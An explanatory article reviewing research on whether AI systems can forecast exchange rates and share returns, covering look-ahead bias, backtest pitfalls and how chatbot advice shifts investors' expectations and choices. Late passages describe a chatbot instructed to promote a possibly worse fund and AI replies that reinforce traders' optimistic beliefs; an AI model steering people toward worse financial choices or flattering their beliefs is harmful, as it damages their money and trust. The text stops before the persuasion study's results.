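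Other economists disagree about how well the explanation works. Nason and Rogers extend it to a broader class of models in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals* (2008). Kano, in a paper with the same title, argues that a discount factor so close to 1 implies that exchange rates and the economy move together in ways that do not match the data.

Engel, Mark and West conclude in *Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think* that beating a random walk is too strict a test of an economic theory. This seems right for a researcher who wants to know what moves exchange rates. It is still the appropriate test for the importer, because a correct explanation that traders have already priced in does not help the importer decide when to buy. A chatbot may explain last month's fall in the Canadian dollar well and still be unable to predict next month's change.

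### How researchers test whether one forecast beats another

A model can have a smaller error than the baseline by luck, so researchers need to know how large a difference luck could produce. Meese and Rogoff ran no formal test in 1983 because their data did not meet the assumptions of the available tests. The random walk almost always had the smallest error, so they could reject the models' superiority without one. Their follow-up, *Was it Real?*, introduced a test that works for overlapping long-range forecasts and found that the models did somewhat less badly in the early 1980s.

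The usual method today is the Diebold–Mariano test. For each period, the researcher subtracts the model's squared error from the random walk's squared error. The average of these differences, d̄, is positive if the model did better. The test divides it by its standard error:

DM = d̄ ÷ √(V ÷ H)

H is the number of forecasts and V is the variance of the differences, adjusted for any correlation between neighbouring periods. In a large sample, a value above about 2 would be unusual if the two forecasts were equally accurate.

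In *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*, Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) applied this test to 18 monthly forecasts of the exchange rate between the US and Canadian dollars, from December 2024 to May 2026. The random walk had an RMSE of 0.0158 Canadian dollars. Linear regression came next at 0.0197, and four more complex machine-learning methods did worse. Yet Agyekum and colleagues report a DM statistic of +3.06 for linear regression and conclude that it significantly outperformed the random walk. The RMSEs and the DM statistic cannot both be correct. The random walk's mean squared error minus linear regression's is 0.0158² − 0.0197² = −0.00014, so the statistic must be negative.

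The models even had a small advantage in this test, because Agyekum and colleagues forecast monthly averages of daily rates. Meese and Rogoff had noted that averaging makes successive changes correlated even when the daily rate follows a random walk. A model could use that correlation to predict the averages, but this would not help someone who buys currency on a particular day.

The best of many models may just be lucky, so Brini adds a procedure that compares all of them together and keeps those that cannot be distinguished from the best. *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) applies the Diebold–Mariano test to large models' forecasts of share returns, which also rarely beat the random walk.

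### Asking GPT-4o to read the economic news

Izadyar reports a more encouraging result for AI. The study uses 174,820 economic announcements from January 1996 to October 2024, covering ten major currencies and 544 indicators, such as inflation and unemployment. For each announcement, Izadyar gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o the currency, the indicator's name, its new and previous figures, and the figure analysts had expected, but no date. GPT-4o classified the news as likely to strengthen the currency, likely to weaken it, or neutral, meaning that the effect would be insignificant or uncertain. For example, when Australia's trade surplus was 4.5 billion instead of the expected 6.1 billion, GPT-4o predicted that the Australian dollar would weaken. Of the labels, 32% were "strengthen", 33% were "weaken" and 35% were neutral.

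Izadyar then combined the labels into an index for each currency:

index = (number of "strengthen" labels − number of "weaken" labels) ÷ total number of labels

A currency with 40 positive, 30 negative and 30 neutral announcements has an index of 0.10. At the end of each month, a simulated portfolio bought the two currencies with the highest index and sold short the two with the lowest, so it profited if the first pair did better than the second. Izadyar tried indices covering periods from the past month to the past 60 months, and those covering 36 months or more worked best.

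The paper's headline result is a Sharpe ratio above 0.7. The Sharpe ratio is a portfolio's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return, usually over a year. A ratio of 0.7 is respectable, but it takes a long time to tell apart from luck. The t-statistic, which measures how many standard errors an average lies from zero, grows with the square root of time:

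t = Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)

Researchers usually look for a t-statistic of at least 2. At a Sharpe ratio of 0.7, reaching that level takes (2 ÷ 0.7)² ≈ 8.2 years of returns. If returns follow a bell curve, the portfolio loses money in about 42% of months and 24% of years.

Izadyar's detailed results are lower than the headline figure. Five versions of the index, covering 36 to 60 months, had Sharpe ratios between 0.47 and 0.60 from 2001 to 2024. At those ratios, reaching a t-statistic of 2 would take 11 to 18 years of data, and the sample is long enough for that. But Izadyar found the best versions only after trying many, so their past performance probably overstates what a user could have expected.

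Some of the return also came from known strategies, such as buying high-interest currencies. When Izadyar adjusted for these, the 48-month index's return fell by about a quarter. The predictions were weaker for exchange rates alone than for returns that included interest, and the importer cares mainly about the exchange rate.

The result has a plausible economic explanation. News about inflation, employment and broad economic activity was the most useful, and central banks consider all three when they set interest rates. Using only these announcements raised the Sharpe ratio by about 40% on average, although Izadyar chose them after seeing which ones had worked.

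### Checking whether the model remembered the answers

GPT-4o's training data extend to October 2023, so most of the test is at risk of look-ahead bias, as are studies of chatbot stock picks. Izadyar ran four checks for this bias.

One check was to ask GPT-4o to guess the year of each announcement. It was right 5.7% of the time, and about 72% of its guesses were "2023". Answering "2023" every time would have scored 4.9%. GPT-4o could not date most announcements when asked, which makes it less likely that it matched each one to later events. This result does not rule out subtler effects of the training data on the labels.

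Izadyar also compared GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5, whose training data end in September 2021. If GPT-4o's labels relied on memory, the two models' indices should have diverged over the next two years, which only GPT-4o's training data covered. The indices remained highly correlated, and the average gap between them did not change significantly. The stable correlation is useful evidence against memory, but the average gap is little evidence either way, because memory would raise the index for currencies that later rose and lower it for those that later fell, and these effects could cancel out. The comparison also did not test the profits from trading on the labels.

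A model might instead have learned general patterns, such as how a currency usually moved after high inflation. To test this, Izadyar asked GPT-4o 1,000 times for the historical correlation between each of two economic indicators and the next month's currency return. The answers varied widely and did not centre on the true values. However, a model can use a pattern without being able to state it as a number.

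In the most informative check, GPT-4o was asked directly whether each currency had risen or fallen in each past month. A portfolio built from the answers had a Sharpe ratio of 0.91. It made most of its gains between 2008 and 2023 and almost none after the training data ended, so GPT-4o had some memory of currency movements. But this portfolio's returns did not explain those of the main strategy, and the two tended to move in opposite directions.

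Together, these checks make it unlikely that direct recall explains the whole result. They cannot replace a test on new data, and only about 12 months of the sample come after October 2023. Even if the strategy's true Sharpe ratio were 0.7, the expected t-statistic after one year would be only 0.7. Izadyar obtained similar results with another language model, DeepSeek-V3, but its training data may contain the same history.

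### Tests on later data

*Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (Kodeih, Alnaggar and Cevik, 2026) avoids this problem by using data from June 2024 to June 2026. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model whose training data end before that period, labelled 927 news articles about US and Canadian monetary policy. Machine-learning models then combined the labels with market data to forecast the exchange rate up to 24 hours ahead.

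The best model accounted for 91.5% of the variation in the exchange rate one hour ahead, compared with 99.9% for the no-change forecast. The model's typical error was more than eight times as large as the no-change forecast's at one hour, and about 2.6 times as large at 24 hours.

The forecasts of direction look better, with 63% to 67% correct. But Kodeih and colleagues filled the weekend hours, when the market is closed, with the last available rate, and counted an unchanged rate as "not up". Consider a rule that says "not up" whenever the market will stay closed for the whole forecast period and "up" at all other times. If the market closes for 48 hours each week, the rule needs no information about the economy and does about as well as the models:

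| Hours ahead | Models' accuracy | Approximate accuracy of the weekend rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 65% |
| 3 | 65% | 65% |
| 8 | 67% | 66% |
| 24 | 63% | 65% |

The models' accuracy may reflect little more than weekends, which they could have identified from the flat recent rates in their input. The AI's reading of the news contributed almost nothing, since removing the sentiment labels changed directional accuracy by an average of 0.02 percentage points.

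A live test of language models forecasting major currencies would be more convincing. *When Agents Trade* (2025) describes a live trading benchmark for AI agents, but it covers shares and cryptocurrencies.

### From a portfolio to one exchange rate

Even if Izadyar's strategy continues to work, it only ranks currencies against each other, which isn't the forecast the importer needs. Suppose the portfolio buys Canadian dollars and sells Swedish kronor, and over the next month the Canadian dollar falls by 1% against the US dollar while the krona falls by 3%. The portfolio makes money, but an importer who waited because the Canadian dollar ranked highly has to pay more for US dollars.

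The advantage for any single currency is also very small. With the 48-month index, the currencies the portfolio bought beat those it sold by about 4.4% a year, or 0.36% a month. If half of that gap comes from each side, a chosen currency has an expected advantage of 0.18% a month, while its rate typically moves by about 3% a month. If returns follow a bell curve, that gives a hit rate of about 52%. At one call a month, a user would need about 400 years to distinguish this from coin flipping. A fund can use such a weak signal by spreading its money over several currencies for decades, but the importer can't, with only one payment to make.

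Izadyar also tested strategies that bet on whether each currency would rise or fall against the US dollar. Those that used only the currency's own index had Sharpe ratios indistinguishable from zero. Those that used an index of US news had ratios of 0.4 to 0.5, but that result is for a portfolio of nine currencies over more than two decades.

The importer can plan around today's rate and ignore the predicted direction. At 1.37 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, the debt is C$137,000, and a typical monthly movement of 2.4% would change it by about C$3,300. An importer who cannot afford to lose that much can buy a forward contract, which fixes the rate now for an exchange in a month. Meese and Rogoff found that forward rates predicted no better than the random walk, but the contract still protects the importer from a rise in the US dollar because it fixes the amount owed in Canadian dollars.

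## Chatbot stock picks tested against the market

Shares give a forecaster more opportunities than currencies do. Most traders follow only a few exchange rates, but US exchanges list thousands of companies, and professional investors watch the smaller ones less closely. A chatbot that picks shares also doesn't need to predict whether the whole market will rise, only which shares will do better than the rest.

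### Trading on headlines

Much of the interest in AI stock picking began with *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (2023), in which Lopez-Lira and Tang asked ChatGPT whether individual news headlines were good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. The latest version of the paper covers 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024. ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have learned what happened next.

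GPT-4, the most capable model in the test, predicted the market's first reaction very well. For overnight headlines, a portfolio that followed its labels would have gained from that reaction on 93% of days. But nobody could have earned this return, because the price moved before people could trade.

Prices then tended to drift in the same direction for another day or two. A simulated portfolio that bought shares with good news and sold short those with bad news, so that it gained when they fell, earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. This is a very high return, but the portfolio traded heavily. With $100 in shares bought and $100 in shares sold short, replacing every holding daily means $400 of trades for a gain of 34 cents, so costs of 0.085% of each trade would erase the profit. The drift was strongest in small companies, whose shares usually cost more to trade. Lopez-Lira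 and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as the firms that quote prices to buyers and sellers all day, could profit from the drift.

The opportunity for profit also seems to have shrunk. The portfolio's Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that prices began to react faster as more investors used language models. They call this evidence suggestive, which seems right because a Sharpe ratio estimated from three months of returns has a standard error of about 2.

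### When the model already knows the outcome

Lopez-Lira and Tang ruled out look-ahead bias through their choice of dates, but other researchers have tested models on years that the training data covered. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o recalled past closing values of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, with an error of less than 1%, but did much worse on dates after its training data ended.

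The diagnostic in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* starts by measuring how much a model remembers. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B, a model from Meta, a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, but no news. They asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, and allowed the answers "up", "down" and "unknown". Memorisation strength, L, is the probability that the model gives to the first two answers together:

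L = P(up) + P(down)

The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999 for Kodak on 29 July 2020. Across 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, L was at least 0.95 in about 23% of cases and close to zero in about 42%. In 2024, after the training data ended, L never reached 0.0001.

A model might remember an outcome and still not use it when it reads a headline. The researchers therefore write its forecast as

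forecast = genuine forecast + γ × L × surprise

The surprise is the part of the next day's return that nobody could have predicted, and γ measures how far the model uses what it remembers. If γ is above zero, the forecasts should work better where L is high. The interaction test looks for this pattern with a regression:

next-day return = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × L + β₃ × (forecast × L) + error

A positive β₃ indicates look-ahead bias, and the estimate was positive. When the model remembered nothing about the day, a verdict one step higher, such as good instead of neutral, was associated with a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher. When L was 1, the difference was 0.30 points. The average across all headlines was 0.21 points, so on these estimates memory accounts for about a third of the apparent predictive power.

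The pattern could have another cause. Models have probably memorized best the days that journalists wrote about most, and headlines on those days may have moved prices more for reasons unrelated to memory. The interaction was no longer significant in the 2024 data, but this can't settle the question because L was so close to zero for every headline that the regression had almost no variation to work with. The test that asked the model the question without any news is more convincing, because the model could then predict returns only from memory. Its answers predicted returns only in the half of cases where L was highest.

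Some of the effect remains after memory is removed. In 2024, each one-step increase in the model's verdict was associated with a next-day return 0.44 points higher, with a t-statistic of 6.47. This effect is larger than in the earlier years, which is hard to reconcile with the decline that Lopez-Lira and Tang found, although the two studies used different models and news sources. Roy and colleagues also cite He, Lv, Manela and Wu, who trained models on text with strict cut-off dates. These models predicted next-day returns about as well as a much larger conventional model, which suggests that look-ahead bias is modest for this task. Language models seem to get some useful information from fresh news, at least over a day and before trading costs.

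### Longer periods and a wider choice of shares

A backtest, which simulates a strategy on past data, can mislead even if the model hasn't memorized that data. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, found that published tests of AI trading systems often covered only a few months and a few well-known shares. For example, the test of FinMem used five shares over six months, and the test of TradingAgents used three shares over three months.

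A test on a short list of shares is prone to survivorship bias, which arises when the test leaves out companies that failed. Suppose that, out of ten companies, five double in value, three end where they began and two go bankrupt. An investor who put equal amounts into all ten would earn 30%, but a researcher who starts from a list of companies that still exist would calculate a return of 62.5%.

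Choosing famous companies can inflate results even more, because many of them became famous by doing well. Earlier studies used Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft. In long-run tests by Li and colleagues, holding one of these shares returned an average of 11% to 38% a year, compared with 6.7% for shares picked at random. Almost any strategy that held these shares some of the time would have looked good.

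Li and colleagues built a testing framework called FINSABER to avoid these problems. It covers 2004 to 2024 and draws shares from the S&P 500 as it stood at each date, including companies that later left the stock exchange. The researchers used it to test FinMem and FinAgent, two similar systems that decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a given share.

They first repeated an earlier six-month test of FinMem, whose developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla. In the repeat, FinMem gained 20% with the model GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o, while holding Tesla shares lost 20%. On Microsoft, however, FinMem did worse with both models than holding the shares, which gained 21%.

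The table shows average annual returns from the longer tests, with Sharpe ratios in brackets. FINSABER chose shares either at random or for their strong past returns.

| Choice of shares | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.7% (0.32) | −0.1% (−0.25) | 4.5% (0.09) |
| Strong past returns | 9.9% (0.38) | 3.6% (0.03) | 14.0% (0.10) |

FinAgent had the highest average return among the past winners, but its low Sharpe ratio suggests that a few large gains produced much of it. Li and colleagues also looked for abnormal returns, meaning returns beyond what the risk and type of the assets held would explain. They found none they could distinguish from luck. The results were poor even though the models may have remembered some of these years, which should have helped them.

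FINSABER is less informative about what to buy, which is the question most people would ask a chatbot. FinMem and FinAgent decide when to own a share, and a system that spends time out of the market will usually fall behind over two decades of rising prices. In one comparison that does bear on what to buy, Li and colleagues chose shares with the selection component of FinCon, another AI trading system, and then held them. These shares returned 6.9% a year, almost the same as the randomly chosen ones, and their value fluctuated much more.

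Ordinary mistakes can also distort backtests. Roy and colleagues first reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 for a method that filtered out forecasts a model might have memorised. They had charged trading costs to the competing strategies but not to their own, and had treated test dates about three weeks apart as consecutive days. After correcting these and other errors, they found that no version of the filter did better than using all the forecasts, so they withdrew the result. They also cite a survey of 164 papers on language models in finance, in which each of five common biases was discussed in no more than 28% of the papers.

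### Recommendations recorded in advance

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by saving each recommendation before anyone knows the outcome. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan have done this daily since August 2025 with versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok (*AI Managed Household Portfolios*, 2026). They asked the chatbots for a portfolio of shares that would beat a market index over the next year, and in separate prompts asked them to manage an existing one.

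The chatbots recommended few shares, and mostly similar ones. According to Altiorem's *AI managed household portfolios*, a summary of the study, one version of ChatGPT chose about 20 shares and put 18% to 20% of the money into the chipmaker Nvidia. Gemini typically chose only four or five. Semiconductor companies made up an average of 41% of the portfolios. The chatbots favoured large companies whose shares had risen strongly over the past year (known as momentum). The shares they chose also had high prices relative to the companies' accounting value.

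Carlin and colleagues conclude that media attention was the main influence on the recommendations. The recommended companies had nearly ten times as many news articles as the average company. Share prices probably reflected most of that coverage already.

The wording of the request also affects the advice. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, found that GPT-5.2's answers to more general questions about saving and investing would move people towards diversified funds. The concentrated portfolios came from requests for shares that would beat the market.

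Over six months, the recommended shares beat the S&P 500 by an average of 1.75 percentage points. Luck alone would seldom produce a lead that large, but this does not mean the chatbots were good at choosing shares.

### How to beat an index without skill

Suppose that someone throws darts at a list of shares that all have a beta of 1.6. Beta measures how strongly a share responds to the market. For each percentage point by which the market does better or worse than cash, these shares tend to do 1.6 points better or worse than cash. If cash returns 2% over the period and the index returns 8%, the expected return on the darts is

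2% + 1.6 × (8% − 2%) = 11.6%

The dart-thrower beats the index by 3.6 points without knowing anything about the companies. If the index falls by 8% instead, the expected return is

2% + 1.6 × (−8% − 2%) = −14%

This is six points worse than the index. The extra return in good times comes from taking more risk, and an investor could get it without advice by borrowing money to buy more of the index.

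The chatbots' portfolios had an average beta of 1.6 when the prompt set no limit. When Carlin and colleagues asked for a beta between 0.9 and 1.1, the chatbots kept choosing portfolios near the top of that range.

The type of company can have a similar effect. If large technology companies have a good year, almost any selection of them will beat the index. Carlin and colleagues therefore compared each recommended share with a group of companies of similar size, with a similar ratio of accounting value to market price and similar returns over the previous year. The abnormal return is the difference between the two:

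abnormal return = return on the share − return on similar companies

This came to 0.64 points over six months, too small to distinguish from zero. The other 1.1 points of the chatbots' lead came from the kinds of shares they chose. An investor could have bought a broad selection of such shares without risking a fifth of the money on one company.

The chatbots may still have had some skill. An extra 0.64 points every six months would be worth having, and it would take much more than a year of data to distinguish such a small advantage from luck. But the comparison does not adjust directly for beta, so the 0.64 points may include some reward for risk.

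### Extrapolating past returns

The chatbots' preference for past winners may come partly from how language models interpret a series of returns. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the last 12 weekly returns of ten unnamed shares and asked it to rank them for the coming week. They did this for 1,283 groups of shares that people had already ranked in an online contest. Leaving out the names made it hard for the model to recall what had happened.

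GPT-4o gave the most weight to the latest weeks and predicted that recent winners would keep winning. But shares that had just risen tended to fall back, so the shares it ranked highly later did worse, on average, than those it ranked low. The people in the contest had made the same mistake.

A user could bet against GPT-4o's rankings, but anyone with the past returns can bet on a reversal without asking it.

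Buying past winners can work, because shares that have done well over a year have often continued to do well for several months. Movements over a week or a month, however, have tended to reverse. A forecaster needs to know which pattern applies, but GPT-4o extrapolated even in simulated series where rises tended to follow falls. The researchers tried asking it to reason step by step and warning it about the bias, and their best prompt reduced the extrapolation by about 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much the same way when asked to forecast the whole market. Newer models may do better.

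In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o ten years of a share's monthly returns and asked for the next month's return, along with a range that should contain it 80% of the time. Across 500 cases, GPT-4o predicted an average return of 2.0%, while the actual average was 1.1%, and its ranges contained the outcome only 69% of the time. A user who took the average and usual range of the same historical returns would have come closer on both measures, predicting an average of 1.4% with ranges that contained the outcome 78% of the time.

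### Live tests with better results

Carlin and colleagues studied what an untrained household investor would get from a chatbot. ThinkAdvisor, a publication for financial advisers, quotes them as saying that a professional might refine the questions "in more precise ways". In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) tested whether better questions help. Both work at Spain's securities regulator, but the paper does not represent its official view.

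At the start of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index, the Ibex 35. A simulated portfolio bought the five highest-scoring shares and sold short the five lowest-scoring. In a simple prompt, the researchers asked which shares would beat the market over the next month. In a structured prompt, they told the chatbot to calculate 12 measures, such as recent news sentiment and the price-to-earnings ratio, and combine them with fixed weights. In a supervised version, a person also checked the answers and had the chatbot correct its mistakes.

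| Type of prompt | Average monthly return above the index | Correct predictions of whether a share would beat the index |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.35% | 55.4% |
| Structured | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Supervised | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The return from simple prompts was indistinguishable from zero. The other returns were very high. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk conclude that chatbots can beat the market with enough guidance and supervision.

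The chatbots' work contained plenty of mistakes to correct. One chatbot used the accounts of a different company, Amadeus Fire, instead of those of the travel technology firm Amadeus. Others treated a low price relative to earnings as a bad sign when the prompt intended it as a sign of good value, or calculated averages outside the range of the numbers averaged.

The record covers only ten months, and with ten observations a t-statistic has to exceed about 2.26 to be significant at the 5% level. Under supervision, the t-statistics for Gemini and Perplexity exceeded that threshold, but those for ChatGPT (2.02) and DeepSeek (1.68) did not. The portfolio returns also exclude trading costs.

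The accuracy figures show much smaller differences. Each chatbot made 350 predictions with each type of prompt, and even if these were independent, luck would typically move its accuracy by about 2.7 percentage points. The gap between simple and structured prompts was 2.5 points. Averaging over four chatbots reduces the noise only somewhat, because they all made predictions about the same shares. 50% is the right baseline only if half of the shares beat the index.

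It is also unclear how much the AI contributed to the structured results. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk chose the 12 measures and their weights, so the AI should be compared with a spreadsheet that applies the same formula to correct data. If the spreadsheet did as well, the predictive value would come from the formula. Reviewers supervising the AI also sometimes kept checking its work after the first trading day of the month, when the simulated portfolio bought its shares. The rules allowed only information from before the month began, but a reviewer who had seen the first few days of prices could have been influenced by them without noticing.

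The strongest evidence of skill comes from a larger US test. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) had a language model rate every company in the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large US companies, on every trading day from April 2025. The model searched the web itself and gave each share a score from −5 to 5. Buying each day's 20 highest-rated shares at the next market opening and selling them a day later returned about 50% by January 2026, while the index gained about 26%.

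After adjusting for the market, company size, momentum and three other common influences on returns, Chen and Pu found an abnormal return of 0.184% a day, with a t-statistic of 2.46. They estimate that trading costs would take less than a tenth of that return. Look-ahead bias cannot explain the result, because the model rated the stocks in advance.

The advantage shrank quickly when the portfolio included more than the top 20 shares, and the lowest-rated shares did no worse than the market. Chen and Pu suggest that good news is easier to recognise online because companies try to obscure bad news. This is plausible, but luck could also produce an advantage that appears only in one small group of shares. The t-statistic of 2.46 passes the usual threshold of 2, but Chen and Pu cite researchers who call for a stricter threshold because investors and academics have tried so many strategies. The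 adjustment also does not remove the effect of a good year for a particular industry, such as semiconductors.

Their results don't necessarily contradict those of Carlin and colleagues, because rating 1,000 companies every night and holding the best 20 for a day is very different from asking for a portfolio to keep for a year. If the advantage is real, it probably comes from reacting quickly to news, as it did in the headline tests. Someone who asks a chatbot for a few good shares and buys them the following week would miss most of it.

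### Short contests and long records

A trading contest between AI models that lasts a few weeks can show very little about their skill. Suppose ten models with no skill each manage an account for two months, and the accounts' returns are independent, with a standard deviation of 30% a year, or about 12% over two months. The best account would be expected to beat the average by about 19 percentage points through luck alone. The winning model would be no more likely than the others to win the next contest.

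Longer records are more informative, but developers may replace a model before it has one. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk note that the companies behind their four chatbots updated them frequently during the ten months. Their results therefore describe a series of models, and people who ask a chatbot for advice today will probably be using a newer one. The newer model may be better at analysing companies, but its users will also be competing with traders who have equally good models.

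Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy people and institutions, provide a much longer record of AI in investing, though most of it predates chatbots. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that funds using AI did better than other hedge funds at first, but their advantage later declined. *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing*, NBER's summary of the research, covers 7,896 US funds between 2005 and 2024. Before 2017, funds that described using AI to predict prices or generate trading signals earned about 0.5 percentage points a month more than the others. After that, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

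The decline also affected funds that had adopted AI early, so the arrival of less capable imitators cannot fully explain it. Competitors may have learned to find the same opportunities, though they probably did not make identical trades, because the returns of AI funds moved together less than those of other hedge funds.

Newer tools may have restored some of the advantage. Sheng's *Generative AI and Asset Management* reports that hedge funds which adopted generative AI after the release of ChatGPT earned abnormal returns 3 to 5 percentage points a year higher than those that did not. Early adopters may be better run in other ways, so the study also used ChatGPT outages to help isolate the tool's effect. It attributes the gains to the funds' AI specialists and to ChatGPT's ability to analyse information about individual companies. Other investment companies gained no significant advantage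 from adopting AI, even though they also employ professionals, so a private investor with a chatbot has little reason to expect one.

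## How AI investment advice changes what people do

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) cites a survey of 836 UK retail investors in which 54% had used AI to get information about investments and 43% said they would use it when deciding where to invest. A worthless forecast causes harm when it changes what people expect and then what they do with their money. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately.

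### How far a forecast moves expectations

Stradi and Verdickt (2024), in *Man vs. Machine*, asked 1,800 Americans with investment experience what the S&P 500 would return over the next 12 months. The average answer was 8.3%. Everyone then read a forecast of 5% with the same short explanation. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be told that it came from analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs, from Goldman Sachs analysts using AI tools, or from an advanced AI model. Participants then gave a second estimate. The five people whose estimates came closest to the actual return would each receive €50.

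The researchers measured the forecast's influence with a learning rate, b:

change in estimate = a + b × (5% − first estimate)

A learning rate of 0 means people ignored the forecast, and a rate of 1 means they adopted it. The rate was 0.52 for forecasts from human analysts, 0.47 for those from analysts using AI, and 0.50 for those from AI alone. Only the drop from 0.52 to 0.47 was statistically significant, and it was small. Someone who first expected 9% would revise that figure by about 0.2 percentage points less if the forecast came from an analyst using AI.

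This is evidence against the assumption that an AI label always makes a forecast more influential. Participants also rated the AI's forecast as slightly less credible than the analysts', by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. But that comparison may have favored the analysts, because they were identified with a famous bank and the AI model was unnamed. In a second experiment with 600 people, Stradi and Verdickt named ChatGPT as the source, and it had somewhat less influence than the analysts, though the evidence for this was weak.

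The averages also combine opposite responses from men and women. Men's learning rate fell from 0.45 with human analysts to 0.37 with AI, while women's rose from 0.61 to 0.66. Democrats and people who knew more about AI also responded relatively well to forecasts involving AI. Greubel and colleagues cite an experiment by Merkle (2025) that points the opposite way from the overall result, in which people were more likely to follow ChatGPT's investment recommendations than a financial professional's.

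All three sources seem to have moved expectations about halfway to the forecast, a learning rate of about one half. The true influence may be smaller, because someone who carelessly typed 25% the first time would probably give a more ordinary answer the second time even without reading a forecast. Stradi and Verdickt had no group that answered twice without a forecast, so they couldn't separate this effect from the forecast's influence. Even so, a learning rate near one half is high for this kind of question. At the end of 2023, the forecasts of 14 investment banks ranged from −6.1% to 17.4%, so whether a reader raised or lowered their expectation could depend on which bank's forecast they saw.

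Supporting detail also affected people's expectations. Participants were more likely to raise their own estimates if the researchers repeated the 5% forecast and added that company earnings should also grow by 5%. A chart of earnings strengthened the effect. In another experiment, people moved further towards an AI's forecast after reading that it used ordinary least squares, a basic statistical method. Reading that it used deep learning had no such effect, although Stradi and Verdickt cite research in which deep learning predicted returns much better.

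### From expectations to investments

A small change in expectations should, in theory, have a large effect on how people invest. The economist Robert Merton's standard model gives the share of wealth to hold in equities as

equity share = (expected return − safe interest rate) ÷ (risk aversion × variance of returns)

With a safe rate of 4%, a standard deviation of 18% and a risk aversion of 3, an investor who expects equities to return 9% should hold about 51% of their portfolio in them. If a forecast lowers that expectation to 7%, the share falls to about 31%. Beutel and Weber (2025) found in *Beliefs and Portfolios* that people's choices in a hypothetical portfolio exercise were about as sensitive to their expectations as this calculation implies. However, Andries, Bianchi and colleagues describe the well-documented puzzle that investors adjust their real portfolios too little when their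 own forecasts change. An experiment that measures only expectations may therefore overstate how much money investors will move.

In *The Double-Edged Mind*, Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) observed investment choices directly, giving each of 374 people a chatbot, a keyword search engine or no extra source of information. According to LeCompte's *Implications of LLM Use in Casual Investment Research*, a summary of the study, participants first chose between an ordinary share fund, a similar fund with environmental and social criteria, and cash, knowing only the options' names. They could then use their source and choose again. The chatbot was Gemini 2.0 Flash, but participants did not see its name. Those who chose a fund received a payment that depended on its return.

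People with the chatbot were more likely than people in the other two groups to enter the stock market and stay invested. They also seemed to find investing easier and to feel more confident in their choices. With about 125 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of around 18 percentage points or more.

The researchers had led participants to hold particular beliefs, and those with the chatbot could also get it to support and strengthen these beliefs, even though the chatbot itself was not biased. *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?* (Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray, 2026) compared how AI and people replied to posts on r/wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum popular with risk-taking traders. The AI was consistently more optimistic about the investments. Asking it to respond as a professional investor narrowed the gap but did not close it. The forum's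 members may be unusually blunt, so this gap does not prove that the AI was too optimistic.

*Interactivity and Illusions of Ability* (Croom, 2026) reports three laboratory experiments that separated the effect of interacting with an AI from the effect of having its help. Interacting with the AI led investors to rate their own ability more highly and made them more willing to invest, but they processed the AI's information less well. Croom argues that interaction makes it harder for people to distinguish their own abilities from the AI's, so they credit themselves with what the AI did.

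*How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.7 million stock-related questions that people asked a Chinese AI platform in the first half of 2024. The questions covered a wide range of tasks, and people asked more of them when companies published news. This is good evidence that people consult AI when they might trade, but it does not show what they would have done without the AI.

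### A choice with a certain right answer

It is hard to judge whether advice has improved an investment decision, because luck can make a poor choice profitable or a good one unprofitable. Greubel and colleagues at the University of Bayreuth avoided this problem by designing a choice between two funds, one of which was certain to do better.

Each participant received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and decided how many units, x, to invest in a fictional share index every time. They then chose between two funds that tracked the index. Fund A charged a commission of 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value. Fund B charged 6 units and took 3%. For either fund,

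final value = (x − commission) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

The index grows by the same amount in both funds, so it doesn't affect which is better. For someone investing 45 units, fund A gives 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 and fund B gives 39 × 0.97 = 37.8, each multiplied by the same growth, so choosing fund B costs them about 3% of the final value. Fund A is better for anyone investing up to 66 units, and fund B is better above that.

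Some participants chose between two funds on their own. Others could exchange messages with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote one of the funds, picked at random. In another version, the chatbot belonged to the participant's bank, and participants knew that the bank could benefit from their choice. The researchers also tested human advisers, who earned £2.50 if the participant chose the fund they were promoting. Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better fund. The table shows how advice changed this percentage.

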